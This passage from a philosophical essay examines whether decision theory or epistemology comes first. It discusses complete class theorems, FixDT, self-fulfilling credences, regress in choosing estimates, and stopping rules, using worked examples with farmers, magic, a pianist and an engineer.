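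So the theorem doesn't settle which prior to have. Even if everyone agrees that the forecast is 80% reliable, a farmer whose initial credence in a wet season is above 0.8 will expect to do best by planting rice whatever the forecast is. One of Demski's readers pointed out that the dominance test also permits certainty. If someone always assigns heads a probability of 0, her quadratic loss is zero whenever the coin lands tails, and every other forecast does worse in that case, so no forecast dominates hers, even if she has no evidence about the coin.

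In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described the class of probability distributions that might contain the true one as a "datum" of the decision problem, and he did not claim to supply such starting points.

### When the state depends on the choice

In its standard form, the theorem also assumes that the states don't depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose magic comes only to people who believe in it, having it adds 100 units of utility, and the effort of believing subtracts 1.

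| | Has magic | Has no magic |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | 99 | −1 |
| Doesn't believe | 100 | 0 |

Someone who believes gets 99 and someone who doesn't gets 0. Not believing appears to dominate believing because it is better by 1 in each column, but choosing it for that reason is the same mistake as arguing that studying is wasted effort whether the student passes or fails.

We can repair the table by choosing states that don't depend on the belief. In one state magic follows belief, and in the other there is no magic for anyone. Believing gives 99 in the first state and −1 in the second, and not believing gives 0 in both. Neither option dominates the other, and believing has the higher expected payoff if the person's credence that magic follows belief is above 0.01. The theorem applies again, but the person now needs a credence about how belief affects the world. The theorem doesn't supply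 that credence, just as it didn't supply the farmer's credence about the season.

This creates a tension in Garrabrant's position. He cites complete class theorems as a reason to put decision theory first, but also argues that the usual reasons for Bayesian probability fail for facts that an agent affects. In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski said he was unsure whether the second argument made sense, and asked whether the theorem could cover sentences about an agent's own probabilities. If Garrabrant is right on both points, the theorem supports his claim about rain, but he needs a different argument for magic.

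### Justifying a method by its results

Jesse Clifton and a co-author criticise "pragmatic principles", which require ways of forming beliefs or making decisions to perform well in some sense. They argue that to avoid dominated strategies, people need only behave as if they were Bayesians with some prior, and don't have to use that prior to make decisions. One of Demski's readers similarly objected that the theorem rationalises a choice without describing how anyone arrived at it, and Demski largely agreed.

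Suppose a farmer thinks her evidence supports no single credence in a wet season, only a range from 0.3 to 0.7. Rice is better at one end of the range and millet at the other, so she regards both as permissible and plants rice because she likes eating it. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.6 would make the same choice, but the farmer doesn't have that credence. Clifton and a co-author note that a more careful rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, protects people with imprecise credences from sure losses over a sequence of choices. Dominance therefore can't settle whether credences should be precise.

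Clifton and a co-author argue that a track record can't by itself justify a method of forming beliefs, such as the forecasting method that saved farmers' hay. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it succeed is still at work. The weather office therefore has to judge whether next summer's weather will resemble earlier summers' in the relevant way. If it trusts that judgement because similar judgements have worked before, it faces the same question again. They conclude that the justification has to end in principles that people accept for reasons other than past success, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

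They make a related objection to methods whose results become good in the long run. Proofs that a method has this property usually assume that an agent can keep trying different strategies and recover from its mistakes. The founder who becomes certain of failure under FixDT cannot do this, because her certainty keeps her from finding out what would have happened if she had been confident.

A commenter replied that Occam's razor is pragmatic too, since we would drop it if it tended to lead to incorrect conclusions. But "incorrect" here means false, not harmful. We would also need a way to tell that the conclusions were false, and we can't test every such method by its results without relying on another.

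The critique doesn't show that results are irrelevant to epistemology. An office that knew how its methods worked could reasonably prefer the one that saved more hay, but it would first need some standards of evidence to tell which one did.

### The estimate behind the choice of a credence

A rule that selects credences has the same need. To work out the expected result of adopting a credence, an agent must estimate what the world would be like if it did so. Greaves's rules take this estimate from the agent's "initial" credences, which she concedes must satisfy a rationality constraint that her theory does not supply. *FixDT* similarly takes the map b as given when it describes how an agent should choose a fixed point.

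If nothing constrains the map, an agent can use FixDT to believe almost anything it likes. Suppose a farmer wants rain, and her map is b(p) = p, so she thinks the chance of rain always equals her credence in it. Every credence is then a fixed point, and she chooses certainty that it will rain because it has the highest expected utility. She has satisfied both the epistemic and instrumental constraints, but if the actual chance of rain is 0.3, her belief is badly wrong. Her mistake is thinking that the weather responds to her credence. She could have learned otherwise from evidence about clouds, which doesn't depend on whether she wants rain.

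Ordinary decision theory leaves such mistakes to epistemology, as in the example of the student who misjudged her exam. Someone who wants decision theory to justify all of epistemology can't do this. If an agent uses a decision rule to choose her estimate too, she needs a further estimate of what would happen if she adopted each possible one.

This circularity objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that some beliefs depend on a choice. An agent can estimate from evidence how the world responds to its credences, then use its desires to choose a credence, without circularity. In the magic case, the person needs to know that magic depends on belief, which they may learn by watching other people.

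### When the estimate affects its own truth

But the estimate might also affect its own truth. Suppose a pianist is preparing for an audition. If he believes that confidence helps performers, his own confidence helps him, and his chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is his credence that he will pass. If he believes that confidence doesn't help, his own makes no difference, and his chance is 0.3.

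The only accurate credence is 0.5 under the first view and 0.3 under the second. Whichever view he held would be correct about him, and his audition record would confirm it. If he wants to pass, he should choose the first. But he can see this only if he also estimates that his view of confidence affects how confidence works for him. *FixDT* leaves open a question of the same form, about what happens when the world reacts to an agent's map.

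The regress can stop if, at some level, what the agent believes no longer affects whether the belief is true. Whether the pianist's view of confidence affects his playing could be a fact about his nerves that stays the same whatever he thinks about it. He can then investigate it like any other fact, perhaps by asking a teacher who has watched him play for years. This seems likely in most human cases, because people's opinions about the effects of their own opinions rarely affect anything else much. But a predictor that could read an agent's whole mind might respond to the agent's estimates at every level.

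Another approach is to treat all the agent's beliefs, including its estimates, as one large state, and look for a state that matches the world it produces. At least one such state exists if a finite list of numbers describes the state, the possible states form a set of the kind Brouwer's theorem requires, and the world responds continuously. The agent can then be accurate without an infinite series of maps. To choose the best accurate state, it would still need to know which states are accurate and what would follow from each.

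An agent might also start with an estimate it has never chosen or checked. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, show how a decision theory can use credences that the agent isn't sure it has. In their example, Jane has a credence of 1/2 in rain but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. She can take a bet that wins $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and loses $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so ordinary expected utility theory recommends taking it, but she is certain to lose because her credence is in fact 1/2. They propose evaluating her options conditional on the credences, utilities and options she really has, in which case she should refuse the bet.

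So an agent can use a decision rule without first examining every credence, and the regress can end at a state the agent is already in. But this only explains how the agent can start. If the pianist begins with the view that confidence is nonsense, a critic needs some standard other than the decision rule, because the rule took that view as its starting point.

### Deciding what to think about

Garrabrant's remaining argument starts from the fact that an agent must choose what to think about. Statistical decision theory already includes part of this idea, because Wald treated the choice of what to observe as part of the decision problem. His example is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods when checking every item would cost too much. The inspector chooses how many items to check, and can use the first results to decide whether to check more.

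The same reasoning applies to calculations that need no new observations. Suppose an engineer can use a cheap beam or a standard one. The cheap beam saves 10 if it is strong enough and costs 40 if it isn't, because she will have to replace it. She has all the measurements but hasn't done the calculation, and her credence that the cheap beam is strong enough is 0.7. If she decides now, the cheap beam has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so she should use the standard one, which has a value of 0.

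If she does the calculation first, she can use the cheap beam when it is strong enough and the standard beam when it isn't. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the calculation is worth 7 to her before its cost. If her credence were 0.99, the cheap beam would already have an expected value of 9.5, and the calculation would raise that only to 9.9. A calculation that costs 2 is therefore worth doing in the first case but not in the second. An ideal Bayesian would never need to do the calculation, because it is already certain of everything that follows from what it knows.

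Working out that the calculation was worth 7 took another calculation. The engineer could have asked whether that second calculation was worth doing, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on. If each round uses up 0.5, fourteen rounds will use up the whole 7. If she has to justify each round with another before starting it, she will never begin. At some point she has to use a procedure she hasn't just decided to use, such as a habit of checking any beam that would be expensive to replace. She can question the habit later, but she will rely on other habits to do so.

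This supports Garrabrant's view that decisions must influence beliefs in an agent with limited time. Someone who puts epistemology first can accept this, because choosing which question to study is different from choosing its answer. The engineer's wish to save money gives her a reason to do the calculation, but no reason to conclude that the beam is strong enough. A colleague who hoped the beam would fail could do the same calculation and should get the same result.

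She might still study only questions whose answers she expects to like, or stop as soon as she gets a welcome one. Suppose that instead of the full calculation she makes rough checks with independent errors. Each gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the beam is strong enough and 0.4 if it isn't. She starts with a credence of 0.7 and stops after the first favourable result, or after two checks.

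| Results | Chance of these results | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First check favourable | 0.680 | 0.824 |
| First unfavourable, second favourable | 0.184 | 0.609 |
| Both unfavourable | 0.136 | 0.206 |

The average of her possible final credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.7, which is where she began. Stopping when she likes the result doesn't raise the credence she should expect to have, provided that she counts every check she made. She can choose how much to learn, but she can't expect that choice to move her credence toward the answer she wants. The founder can expect to move hers by choosing a confident belief about her investors, because her choice also changes the chance that they will give her the money.

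Thinking about a question can affect the answer. A climber who starts calculating how far he could fall may jump worse. He can avoid this by making an ordinary decision to think about something else, as long as he can make it before he starts calculating.

### Three orders compared

The three possible orders are to settle beliefs first, decisions first, or both together. Each requires something different at the start.

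An agent that settles its beliefs before applying a decision rule needs a prior and a way to weigh evidence. These are enough to form a belief about whether it will rain. But the spell works only if the agent's credence in it is at least 0.9, so correcting errors leads the agent to a credence of 0 or 1, depending on its starting credence.

Calculating expected utilities requires credences, so putting decisions first seems to require a different kind of rule. Wald also studied minimax rules, which make the worst possible result as good as it can be and don't use a prior. The farmer who follows such a rule chooses between rice and millet by tossing a fair coin, because this guarantees her an expected payoff of 5.5 in either season. She needs only a list of possible seasons and the payoffs in each.

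This rule handles the spell badly. Suppose having magic adds 100 to the agent's utility and believing subtracts 1, and the agent's list includes a world where magic follows belief and a world with no magic. Believing could leave the agent 1 worse off with no magic, so the rule recommends not believing, even if the evidence that magic follows belief is overwhelming. If the agent drops the world with no magic from its list, the rule recommends believing. The recommendation therefore depends on which possibilities the agent takes seriously, and deciding that is part of epistemology.

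An agent that settles belief and choice together, as in FixDT, starts with an estimate of how chances depend on its credences. The table compares the three orders when the chance of rain is 0.3 and the agent wants the spell to work.

| Order | Needed at the start | Credence in rain | Credence that the spell will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief first | Prior and standards of evidence | 0.3, given enough evidence | 0 or 1, depending on the starting credence |
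| Decision first, by minimax | List of possible states and their payoffs | Not needed | Low, if a world with no magic is on the list |
| Both together | Estimate of how chances respond to credences | 0.3, if the estimate is right | 1, if the estimate is right |

An agent that follows the first order and settles its beliefs first can end up with the same belief as the FixDT agent, which follows the third, provided it can treat changing its own credence as an act, just as the woman could take a pill to make herself believe in magic. This agent has a settled credence about the spell while it calculates and then replaces it, whereas the FixDT agent has no credence about the spell until it chooses one.
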